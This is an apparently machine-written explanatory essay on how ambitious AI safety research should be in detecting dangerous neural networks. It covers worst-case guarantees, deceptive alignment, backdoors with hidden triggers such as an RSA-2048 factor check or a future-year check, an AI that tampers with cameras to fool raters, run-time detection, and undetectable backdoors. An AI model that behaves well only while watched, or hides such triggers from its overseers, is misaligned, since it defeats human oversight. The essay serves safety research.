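# Worst-case guarantees or an easier target: how ambitious should the search for dangerous neural networks be?

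## What is a worst-case guarantee about a neural network, and what does detection mean?

AI safety researchers who work on detecting dangerous neural networks want to know whether a trained model would ever do something seriously harmful, including in circumstances its developers never tested. They disagree about how strong an answer to look for. Some want a guarantee that holds even under the least favourable assumptions, while others think this is unachievable and would rather solve a smaller problem.

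A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output, such as an answer or a label. Its architecture fixes the order of the arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. The largest models have trillions of weights, and two networks with the same architecture but different weights can behave entirely differently. Instead of setting the weights by hand, developers choose a numerical score for outputs, and a training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps to improve the score on a large set of examples. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a search through the space of possible weights. The search depends on what the network does with the examples, but it puts little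 direct constraint on how the network does it, and none on what the network would do with inputs that never came up in training.

An input distribution assigns a probability to each possible input. Training examples come from one distribution, and users' later requests come from another, which nobody can write down exactly. Training improves the average score on the first, but a model with a good average can still fail disastrously on rare inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a theoretical research group behind much of the work on this subject. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that may be safe in general, but for which a single suggestion leading to large-scale harm would be a catastrophe. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes the same gap in reinforcement learning from human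 feedback, the technique developers use to train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. This technique is good at improving average behaviour but gives no good guarantee about the worst behaviour. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes settings where no single action is catastrophic, so developers aim for good average performance, from settings where one action could be, so they must avoid the worst failures.

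Black-box methods examine a network using only its inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its weights and the intermediate numbers, called activations, that it computes on the way to an output. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, concedes that the line between them is somewhat arbitrary, because people usually call ordinary training black-box although it uses gradients, which depend on the network's internals. He shows why the difference could still matter with the example of a model that works out the current year from the documents it receives. If the year is earlier than 2032, the model behaves exactly as its developers want, and otherwise it does something completely different. To trigger the second behavior, a black-box tester has to produce documents that pass for ones from 2032 or later. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles may not be enough, since a capable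 model could notice the remaining inconsistencies. The hope is that white-box methods would let developers find this branch in the computation and remove it without ever producing a convincing document from the future.

### How testing misses a rare failure

Suppose that a model M receives inputs x from a distribution D, and that a catastrophe detector C labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x comes from D. The Alignment Research Center assumes that C is practical to use in training but takes too many resources to run on everything the finished model produces, so developers cannot simply check every output and block the catastrophic ones.

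Now suppose the model fails on one input in a million. A tester draws 10,000 inputs at random from D and checks each output. The chance that all the outputs are harmless is 0.999999 to the power 10,000, or about 99%, so the test has about a 1% chance of showing any failure. If users then run the model a billion times on inputs from D, they should expect about 1,000 failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure beforehand, the tester would need about three million inputs. If all 10,000 outputs are harmless, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the true rate here.

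It may be feasible to run three million tests, so in this case more sampling would solve the problem. Hilton is concerned with cases where it would not, such as a failure rate below one in a billion when the tester can run only a billion tests. Such small probabilities are worth estimating because inputs change, whereas the calculation above assumed that users draw from the same distribution as the tester. The model that waits for 2032 may have a failure rate close to zero on today's documents, but in 2032 the rate would be close to one. This is why Hilton describes estimating these small probabilities as really about worst-case behaviour.

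In adversarial training, a red team of people or programs searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developers then train the model on those inputs. This can work much better than drawing inputs at random, but the red team still has to find an actual failing input. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team's procedure as another input distribution. Its probability of producing a failure can be above zero but still too small for the red team ever to find one.

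### Four senses of "worst case"

A worst-case guarantee is a claim that holds for every case in a stated class. An average-case guarantee holds for typical cases in the class, or on average under some probability distribution over it. The meaning of "worst case" therefore depends on the class, which in this literature may consist of inputs, networks, training processes or possible empirical facts about machine learning. A claim can be worst-case over one of these and average-case over another.

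The claim that a network produces no catastrophic output on any input is worst-case over inputs. The claim that it fails on fewer than one in a million inputs drawn from D is average-case. Suppose a procedure can certify that small networks have no failures on any possible input, and it succeeds for 99 in 100 networks with randomly chosen weights. Each certificate is worst-case over inputs, but the procedure is only average-case over networks, so it might fail on a network that somebody built to defeat it.

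Ordinary random sampling has the opposite combination, a guarantee that is worst-case over networks but concerns only the average over inputs. Ten thousand random inputs determine a network's failure rate to within about one percentage point, at 95% confidence, even if an adversary chose the weights. That margin is too wide to measure a failure rate of one in a million. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* presents as one of the group's best results an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks built from successive layers of units. The algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, and does so more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm's error bound is an average over random choices of the weights, so the error on a particular network, especially a trained one, could be far larger.

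A network's training history can contain information that its finished weights do not readily reveal. A method that works for every training process, provided that it can watch the training, therefore offers a weaker guarantee than one that works for every network given the weights alone. Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, argues that researchers often confuse two situations. He uses worst-case reasoning about the actions of a hostile model, but average-case reasoning about the training process that might create it. A misaligned AI may work against its overseers, and then blocking some of its harmful strategies achieves little, since it can use the ones that remain. Gradient descent has no such aim. If there are dangerous networks that would pass through training undetected, what matters on his account is how common they are among the networks that training might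 find. If half of those networks were safe, the developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one.

The remaining sense concerns facts that nobody yet knows, chiefly how training on one set of situations shapes behaviour in others. Shlegeris, among others, draws a parallel with cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a scheme that is secure under this assumption also works in easier conditions. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, applies a similar standard to alignment. He wants methods that would likely work even if competitive training always produced models that do what training rewards only because it is rewarded. He sees other approaches as relying on an empirical bet that developers can steer what a model learns by adjusting some details of its training. A method can meet this standard and still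 be imperfect in other respects. For example, a monitor that caught 99 in 100 catastrophic outputs, however training shaped the model, would be worst-case over this empirical question and average-case over inputs.

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because people switch from one class of networks to another partway through an argument. A proof that no efficient method can find danger in every possible network does not rule out a method that works on the networks gradient descent produces. Likewise, a method's success on a thousand ordinary networks is no evidence that it works on a network whose designer was trying to hide something.

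### Deceptive alignment, backdoors and triggers

The worst case matters in this field because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it is being trained, and would behave otherwise when it sees signs that training is over. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term with a toy example. A robot moves on a three-by-three grid for five runs. Its designers reward it for reaching corner A, but the network that controls it has come to pursue corner B across all five runs. Training can change the network's weights after each of the first two runs, but not after that. If the robot goes to B on the first run, training corrects it, and it goes to A on every later run. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves it alone and it can go to B on the last three, so a network with the wrong goal does better by behaving well in training.

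The example assumes that the network has complete knowledge of the set-up. According to Hubinger and colleagues, it works only if the model has an objective that extends beyond the current update to its weights, can represent that training selects for a particular objective, and expects the threat of modification to end. They treat the phenomenon as hypothetical and consider whether these conditions are possible separately from whether they are likely.

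A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs and almost identically on all others. The trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that sets off the different behaviour. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this precisely for functions that output 0 or 1. The original function f and the backdoored function f\* disagree with probability at most ε, a small number, on a random input from the distribution D, but they disagree on the trigger x\*.

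The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* uses this as an analogy for deception. The original function corresponds to a model that behaves well everywhere, the backdoored function to a deceptive model, and the trigger to any clue that training has ended. In Hilton's example, the trigger is a convincing sign that the year is 2032. ARC acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because an attacker plants a backdoor on purpose, whereas a deceptive model would come out of ordinary training. Analysing deception as a backdoor therefore means treating the training process as an adversary and considering the worst case, even though the process may have no hostile purpose.

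### Static and run-time detection

Static detection means judging from the weights alone, before any particular input is given, whether a model is dangerous. Run-time detection, which the papers call dynamic detection, means judging whether the current input is a trigger. A successful static detector would identify the model that waits for 2032 as dangerous today. A run-time detector could go years without flagging anything, but would have to flag the first convincing document when it arrived, early enough for the operator to withhold the output or hand the task to another system. Run-time detection is a narrower task because it covers one input at a time, but the detector has to keep working for as long as the model is in use. Both differ from a catastrophe detector, which judges the output and doesn't have to identify what triggered it.

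Detection can be defined to allow some errors. Christiano and colleagues define run-time detection through a game in which the defender receives, with equal probability, either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger. The defender must accept the first and reject the second, so both false alarms and missed triggers lose the game. Random guessing wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable with a given confidence if some detection strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

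The guarantee against "every attacker" is worst-case over input distributions and over both the original and backdoored functions, but average-case over triggers. The attacker, who knows the detection strategy, first chooses the distribution and the original function. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker chooses the backdoored function afterwards. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning, so averaging over random triggers is one of the weakest parts of the analogy.

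The game also makes triggers and harmless inputs equally likely, so a detector with an excellent win rate might still be unusable in deployment, where triggers may be much rarer. If one input in a million is a trigger, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it could catch.

### Three positions on what to attempt

One position is that research should seek methods that work even in the worst case. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, defends this by arguing that existing methods could all fail together if the facts about training turn out badly. He mainly means the worst case over empirical facts, although ARC's theoretical work has often considered the worst case over networks as well.

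On another view, detecting danger in an arbitrary network is too hard, and research should choose a narrower problem. It could consider only networks that ordinary training produces, ask only about the current input, or give the detector a record of how training went. Shlegeris's point about gradient descent lends this view some support, because it implies that how common dangerous networks are matters more than whether any exist. But choosing a good restriction is difficult. In the backdoor setting, as the Alignment Research Center puts it, an adversary without constraints always wins, while any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

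A third position is more about how to proceed than which goal to aim for. Its supporters would develop methods for analysing a network's mechanism in small steps that they can check, starting with networks far simpler than a frontier model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has taken this approach in its recent work. Its researchers take one architecture at a time, with random weights, and try to deduce from the weights an estimate that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. ARC conjectures that this is possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. It has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random multilayer perceptrons.

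The positions overlap. Christiano holds both the first and the third, and a researcher who had given up on arbitrary networks could still work through mechanistic methods step by step. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sees the average-case results as a beginning. One strategy it describes for going further is to find enough structure in an unusual network to treat it as a typical member of some other distribution, for which an average-case method would be enough.

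## Why would anyone aim for the worst case?

Christiano argued for worst-case methods in February 2018. If a powerful machine learning system fails catastrophically, he wrote, it may quickly cause irreversible damage, so good average performance is not enough. He wanted systems that never fail too badly, even with small probability or on inputs unlike those in training. He considered the difficulty of achieving this one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing kinds of machine learning might prove impossible, if the empirical facts were also unfavorable.

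Christiano was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and much less with benign failures, which come from incompetence. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger similarly treats honest mistakes as acceptable, along with failing to do anything interesting. A model that refused every difficult request would therefore meet the standard, although it would be of little use. But a benign failure can become malign. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts what people prefer and then searches for the strategy that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search may find a strategy that exploits the error, so that the system's intelligence works against people's real preferences.

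Christiano also assumed an overseer considerably smarter than the model in training. He hoped to get one through amplification, in which people answer hard questions with the help of many AI assistants. He thought it realistic that such an overseer could recognise a malign output when it saw one. The task would then be to find a model that never produces a malign output.

### Adversarial training, verification and interpretability

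With a capable overseer, a red team would know when it had found a catastrophic input, and developers could train the model on it. But Christiano worried that adversarial training would probably leave some failures, however hard the red team searched. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. Searching a thousand times longer would then find only about ten more failures, since 2^10 is 1,024. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so a deployed model will fail in many ways that the red team never found.

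Verification aims instead to certify that the system behaves well on every input. One difficulty is the complexity of large networks. Christiano thought this might be manageable if developers trained the network to be easy to verify and only certified a property that it satisfied by a comfortable margin. The other difficulty is specification, because a proof needs a mathematical definition of catastrophe, and an overseer made of people and machines is not one. Developers could train a model of the overseer and use that as the specification. This model could be much slower than the one they deploy, so developers would be using verification to turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one, but they would still need a reason to trust the slow one. Existing verification methods also tend to assume that consulting the specification takes little compute, which would not be true of a slow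 model of an overseer.

He suggested a way round part of this problem by comparing the two methods. A red team looks for one bad input, but ruling out every attack this way would require listing all possible inputs and showing that each is harmless, and that list would be far too long to write. A proof can be shorter if it rules out a larger set of attacks, including some that correspond to no real input. Suppose that a network's output is the sum of two internal units, each of which always lies between 0 and 1, and that an output above 3 would be catastrophic. An adversary who could set both units directly would reach only 2, so no real input is dangerous, and the proof needs only the ranges of the two units. If the catastrophic level were 1.5, this adversary would succeed by setting both units to 1. That might be a false alarm, because there might be no input that makes both units so high,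 but the developers would need a more detailed proof to show this.

Christiano's third angle was interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computation is doing. Gradient descent makes a network intelligent only by improving what it does on the training data, so it won't make a part intelligent if that part never does anything there. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use parts of the network that are already active in training, but under different conditions. Christiano inferred that the model must in some sense be testing for those conditions during training, and that developers might detect this by studying the network on ordinary data. The argument does not extend to arbitrary networks, because an adversary could put an intelligent but inactive part into one by hand.

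Developers who found a failure this way could create suitable examples to train it away. Christiano was wary of doing this repeatedly, because it might remove only the failures that people can understand. He thought that developers who found one potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their tools. He saw no convincing reason why any of the three approaches must fail, and hoped that they would work in combination. But the lack of a known fatal flaw is far from a guarantee, and for interpretability in particular it is unclear how anyone would show that the tools had revealed every possible failure.

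### The RSA-2048 example

Christiano's example of a failure that adversarial training cannot find uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, despite a public challenge to find them. The model in the example checks every input for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048, and it behaves badly only if it finds them.

The check is a single multiplication, which takes a computer a fraction of a second, but the red team has to factorise the number to trigger the bad behaviour. If the two factors are of similar length, as is usual in cryptography, a random guess of the right length has less than one chance in 10^300 of being one of them. A gradual search does no better, because nearly correct factors don't change the model's behaviour, so nothing shows whether the search is getting closer. Even an adversary who understood the model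 perfectly would know what kind of input to look for but couldn't write one down. Adversarial training therefore never has a failure to train on, and the model behaves badly once somebody publishes the factors and they appear in its input.

Hubinger points out that the same thing can happen with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. A more ordinary example is a convincing sign that the year is 2032. Some conditions may even be impossible to meet. The hash function SHA-512 turns any text into a string of 512 bits, and cryptographers expect that some text produces all zeros, but nobody has proved it. Developers might let the red team prove that a trigger exists instead of producing it. This would work for RSA-2048, because mathematicians know that the number has factors, but not for the string of zeros.

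A model that misbehaves at random is easier to deal with, and Hubinger calculates how likely it is to fail in deployment. Suppose the model has behaved acceptably on all n steps of training and will run for m steps in deployment, and every step is drawn independently from the same distribution. Let p be the unknown chance of acceptable behaviour on one step, with all values of p equally likely at the start. After n acceptable steps, the probability density of p is (n + 1)p^n. Averaging p^m over this density gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the model behaves acceptably throughout deployment, so the chance of at least one failure is m/(n + m + 1). This is about 1% if deployment is a hundredth as long as training, and about half if the two are equally long. The calculation does not cover the RSA-2048 model, because the appearance of the factors would break the assumption that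 training and deployment steps come from the same distribution.

Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of producing a complete one, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. The descriptions have to be general enough for the adversary to find a bad one if any exists, but a safe model must still be able to pass. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not a fair description, because it already specifies the failure the adversary is supposed to find. Hubinger would score each description instead of drawing this line by hand. The score is the probability that a matching input turns up in deployment, multiplied by the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. An unfair description then scores low if matching inputs are very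 unlikely.

The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody can write the input needed to test the model directly. Researchers have to estimate it from the model's internals. They could also edit the network so that it acts as though the check had succeeded, and watch what it does. This should work if the check is a visible piece of the network with a single connection to the bad behaviour. It may fail if the check is sufficiently scrambled, because telling whether two circuits compute the same function can take an impractical amount of computing. It could also raise false alarms about a harmless model that contains a prediction of how a hostile opponent would act.

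### Why a harder standard might be easier to work with

In 2021 Christiano described the research method that follows from these concerns. He wanted to avoid egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He looked for training methods that would do this in the worst case, even if the empirical facts about training turned out to be as unfavorable as possible. He would propose an algorithm, look for any plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or becomes uncompetitive with less safe alternatives, and then revise the algorithm or look for a new one.

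In Christiano's own examples, the first algorithm is an AI that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan and chooses plans whose predicted videos people like. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the people rating the videos. It finds a plan that secretly gathers resources and tampers with the cameras so that they show a fiction more attractive than any real outcome. Christiano therefore considered adding AI assistants to point out consequences the raters had missed. But the AI's knowledge may have come from an enormous search through possible models of physics, a search that nobody can divide into pieces small enough for the assistants to check. In that case, the raters still couldn't tell what was happening out of the cameras' view.

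Christiano next revised the algorithm to search for a model that people can understand and use to predict the same videos. He then imagined an AI that describes the world only in terms of atoms and reads the videos directly off its simulation. Adding facts about people or objects would make such a model more complicated without improving its predictions, so nothing in the search would favor including them. He found that this story contradicted itself, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. A more complicated version, in which the AI reasons about some things only roughly, did not have this flaw, and he went back to improving the algorithm.

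None of these steps required training a model. Christiano expected this to make the research faster, since it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also work with simple or extreme cases, because an algorithm that should work in every case should work in those. They can start before anyone knows what advanced AI will look like. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could describe a plausible way it could fail. If the search failed, he thought it would probably identify simple situations in which misalignment seemed unavoidable, which would be useful to know.

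At best, Christiano expected this method to yield convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a story, which would fall short of a proof of safety. He also thought theory and experiments should proceed in parallel, partly because a safe algorithm might need 1.01 times the resources of an unsafe one or 101 times, and only measurement could settle which. He gave about even odds that no major theoretical insight was coming and that empirical work was all that mattered. The method also trades precision for speed. A theorist in computer science can specify a hard case completely, but a story about the world always leaves something out, so two researchers may disagree about whether it is plausible and have no agreed way to decide.

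### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different way to get guarantees. The AI system would stay as it is, even if nobody can interpret it, but there would have to be a proof about its behaviour or about each output. The proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

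For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of driving rules and limits on collision risk, and the world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other road users. Other drivers are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check safety against every behaviour in the set. This would give a worst-case guarantee over human behaviour, provided the set includes what people actually do.

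The proposal is a family of methods of varying strength. The weaker verifiers include informal tests and automated red-teaming, while one of the strongest gives a bound on the failure probability that is certain to hold relative to the world model. World models range from opaque trained simulators, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to descriptions proved consistent with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require the strongest verifiers, and hope that AI systems restricted to mathematics and computer science could do much of the proving.

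Errors in the world model limit how much safety even a perfect proof can guarantee. In a simple case from the paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each of n steps. A system that is provably safe according to the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, that bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

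The main published objection is that nobody can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs concern symbols, and that the physical world is not a system of symbols with known rules. He discusses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer's hardware would work. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software.

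Dickson thinks biology is much further out of reach. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He adds that the simulation would need to start from detailed measurements of the body. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

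*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, a proof that covers all the possibilities it allows also covers reality, even without complete data about the starting conditions. A run-time monitor could watch for observations that the model had ruled out and switch to a cautious backup system. Guarantees could also cover short periods, with the system shutting down unless the verifier approves it for the next one.

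This reply answers the demand for exact simulation, but a model that allows too many possibilities may be useless. If it allows any reader to do anything with a chatbot's answer, the verifier can hardly approve any answer. Ruling out the harmful uses would require the detailed knowledge of people that Dickson considers unobtainable. The proposal is therefore much more convincing for narrow tasks. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will not make certain listed pathogens, one of the paper's own examples, requires no simulation of a human body.

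Omohundro, who developed a related proposal with the physicist Max Tegmark, responded in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems to be provably safe. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can write a program along with a proof that it stops. Being able to choose the system makes verification easier in the same way, but it doesn't make the surrounding world easier to model.

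Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that, under the proposal, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend that effort directly on identifying threats. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least writes them down where others can inspect them. This helps with auditing but doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true.

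### Is the worst case too much to ask?

People often object that the counterexamples in Christiano's method may never arise. Training probably won't produce a model that checks its inputs for the factors of RSA-2048, or one that represents the world only as atoms. Christiano accepted that networks would not learn anything so simple. He replied that powerful models will still take steps resembling logical deduction or physical modelling, and that he knew of no alignment technique that works because a network is complicated. He doubted that a technique that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning. This is a good reason to test techniques on simple cases, but it doesn't show that a technique must pass all of them. The RSA-2048 model shows that a certain kind of search can fail completely, but not how often training produces such models.

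The standard may also be unattainable, and Christiano named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that strict definitions of safety, trust and general intelligence are incompatible. Safe here means never making a false claim, and generally intelligent means always matching or exceeding human capability. This result does not rule out Christiano's goal, because he allows honest mistakes and does not require a model to match people at everything. Results about arbitrary networks more directly threaten methods meant to work on every possible network. Christiano's general reply to doubts about feasibility was that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear explanation of why there is none. He conceded that alignment is much less precisely stated than the problems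 he had in mind, which weakens the comparison.

Another criticism is that researchers who work from concrete failure stories will neglect dangers that nobody can yet describe. Christiano answers that solving the hardest problems one can describe tends to teach general lessons, and that a vague sense of danger is a poor guide to what to work on. But if nobody can think of a failure story for an algorithm, the algorithm may be safe, or people may not have been imaginative enough, and the method gives no reliable way to tell which.

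The most practical objection is that a method which fails in the worst case may still work in the likely one. Worst-case research does not refute this, so its supporters have to argue that the likely case is not reassuring enough. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, challenged the common assumption that more capable systems would become robust without special effort. It noted that superhuman game-playing programs remained highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, so worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average performance. That evidence came from deliberate attacks on particular systems and did not show how often such failures would occur without an attacker.

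Christiano argued in 2026 that existing methods could all fail together, and a small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each of three safety methods has a 90% chance of working. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a thousand. If they all rely on the same assumption about how training shapes behaviour, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, all three fail one time in ten, and adding a fourth method that relies on it does not help. A method that works without the assumption could be worth developing even if it is less likely to work than any of the three. How much effort it deserves depends on how likely the shared assumption is to be false, which is an empirical question that the worst-case argument does not settle.

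## How hard is it to find danger in an arbitrary network?

Computer scientists have proved that, under some widely believed assumptions, no efficient method can solve certain versions of static detection. What this means for AI safety depends on which networks the detector has to handle. The essay *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* separates three problems. The hardest is worst-case detection, where the detector receives an arbitrary network and must decide whether some input makes it produce a bad output. Next is tamper detection, where an adversary may have interfered with the process that produces the networks, and the detector must tell from the resulting networks whether this happened. The easiest is average-case detection, where ordinary training, with no adversary, produces some networks with backdoors, and the detector must decide whether a particular network has one.

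The essay proves that worst-case detection is hard and cites a cryptographic result on tamper detection. It reports a conjecture that average-case detection is easy, but gives no source for it.

### Worst-case detection and 3SAT

The proof uses 3SAT, a standard problem about variables that can be true or false. A clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". A formula joins several clauses with "and". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. Anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly, but n variables have 2^n possible assignments. For 300 variables that is about 2 × 10^90, far too many to try one by one.

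Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a proof that an efficient algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would lead to efficient algorithms for everything in NP. 3SAT is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm for it exists, although nobody has proved this. The essay describes NP-hard problems as exponentially hard in the worst case, which is slightly more than anyone has proved.

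The essay shows that worst-case detection is also NP-hard by turning a 3SAT formula into a network that can produce a bad output exactly when the formula has a solution. An efficient detector would then solve 3SAT efficiently. The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. An output counts as bad if it reaches a certain threshold.

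Let +1 stand for true and −1 for false. A network accepts any real number as an input, so something has to stop it from reaching the threshold with values such as 0.5. The essay uses this combination of four ReLU units for each input x:

g(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 2σ(x − 1) − 2σ(−x − 1)

g(x) is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, and falls back to 0 at x = 2. Negative inputs behave the same way, so g(x) is 1 only when x is +1 or −1, and smaller everywhere else. With n inputs, the total can reach n only if every input is exactly +1 or −1.

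Each clause then adds a penalty. For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", the network subtracts σ(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2). If all three parts are false, then x₁ = −1, x₂ = −1 and x₃ = +1, so the expression in brackets is 3 − 2 = 1 and the penalty is 1. If at least one part is true, the expression is at most 1 − 2 = −1, and the ReLU turns it into zero.

The essay's example has four variables and four clauses:

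(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₄)

The threshold is 4. Setting all four variables to true satisfies every clause. Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ and x₄ to false breaks the second clause, because all three of its parts are then false.

| Part of the network | All four true | x₁, x₂ true; x₃, x₄ false |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of g over the four inputs | 4 | 4 |
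| Penalty for clause 1 | σ(−3) = 0 | σ(−5) = 0 |
| Penalty for clause 2 | σ(−3) = 0 | σ(1) = 1 |
| Penalty for clause 3 | σ(−1) = 0 | σ(−5) = 0 |
| Penalty for clause 4 | σ(−3) = 0 | σ(−1) = 0 |
| Output | 4 | 3 |

The same reasoning works for any formula. The output reaches n only if every input is +1 or −1 and no clause incurs a penalty, so the inputs give a solution. If the formula has no solution, no input gets above n − 1, because moving an input away from +1 or −1 can reduce the penalty for a broken clause but lowers g by at least as much. This gap of at least 1 means that the difficulty doesn't come from telling apart almost equal outputs. The network is also small, with four units per variable and one per clause, or 20 units in the example.

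Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had already published a peer-reviewed version of this result. Their problem was to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. They claimed that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found mistakes in both halves of the proof. For example, one part of the construction was supposed to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, and Katz and colleagues corrected this part of their construction in a later version.

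Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, like the network in the essay. It is also NP-hard when every weight must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, although that proof uses more layers. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the result to networks that use only ReLU units. The problem is easier when the network has few of these units. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once an algorithm has fixed which ones are on, it can solve the remaining problem efficiently by linear programming. With k units there are at most 2^k cases to try, which is manageable for ten units but not for a thousand.

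### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own data. But the company may have kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

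Suppose a tester receives a classifier that is equally likely to come from the honest training procedure or the tampered one. A tester who guesses will be right half the time. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time tester can beat this by more than a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any higher power of n as the problem size n grows. A white-box tester here has the training data as well as the weights.

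Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the backdoor's key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. This holds even if the algorithm can read the weights, although it might then detect that somebody has added something to the network.

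The white-box result rules that out too, but for a much narrower class of models. These have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. In the main version the hidden units compute cosines, a method known as random Fourier features. The adversary uses the prescribed data and training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. Cryptographers already rely on this assumption for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar result for one hidden layer of ReLU units assumes it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network of connections.

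An efficient static detector that approves 99% of the honestly trained classifiers in this class must therefore approve very nearly 99% of the backdoored ones. Otherwise it could distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same argument to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Suppose a training procedure always produces classifiers that have no adversarial examples. If the procedure has an undetectable backdoor, an adversary can produce a classifier for which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a perfectly robust one.

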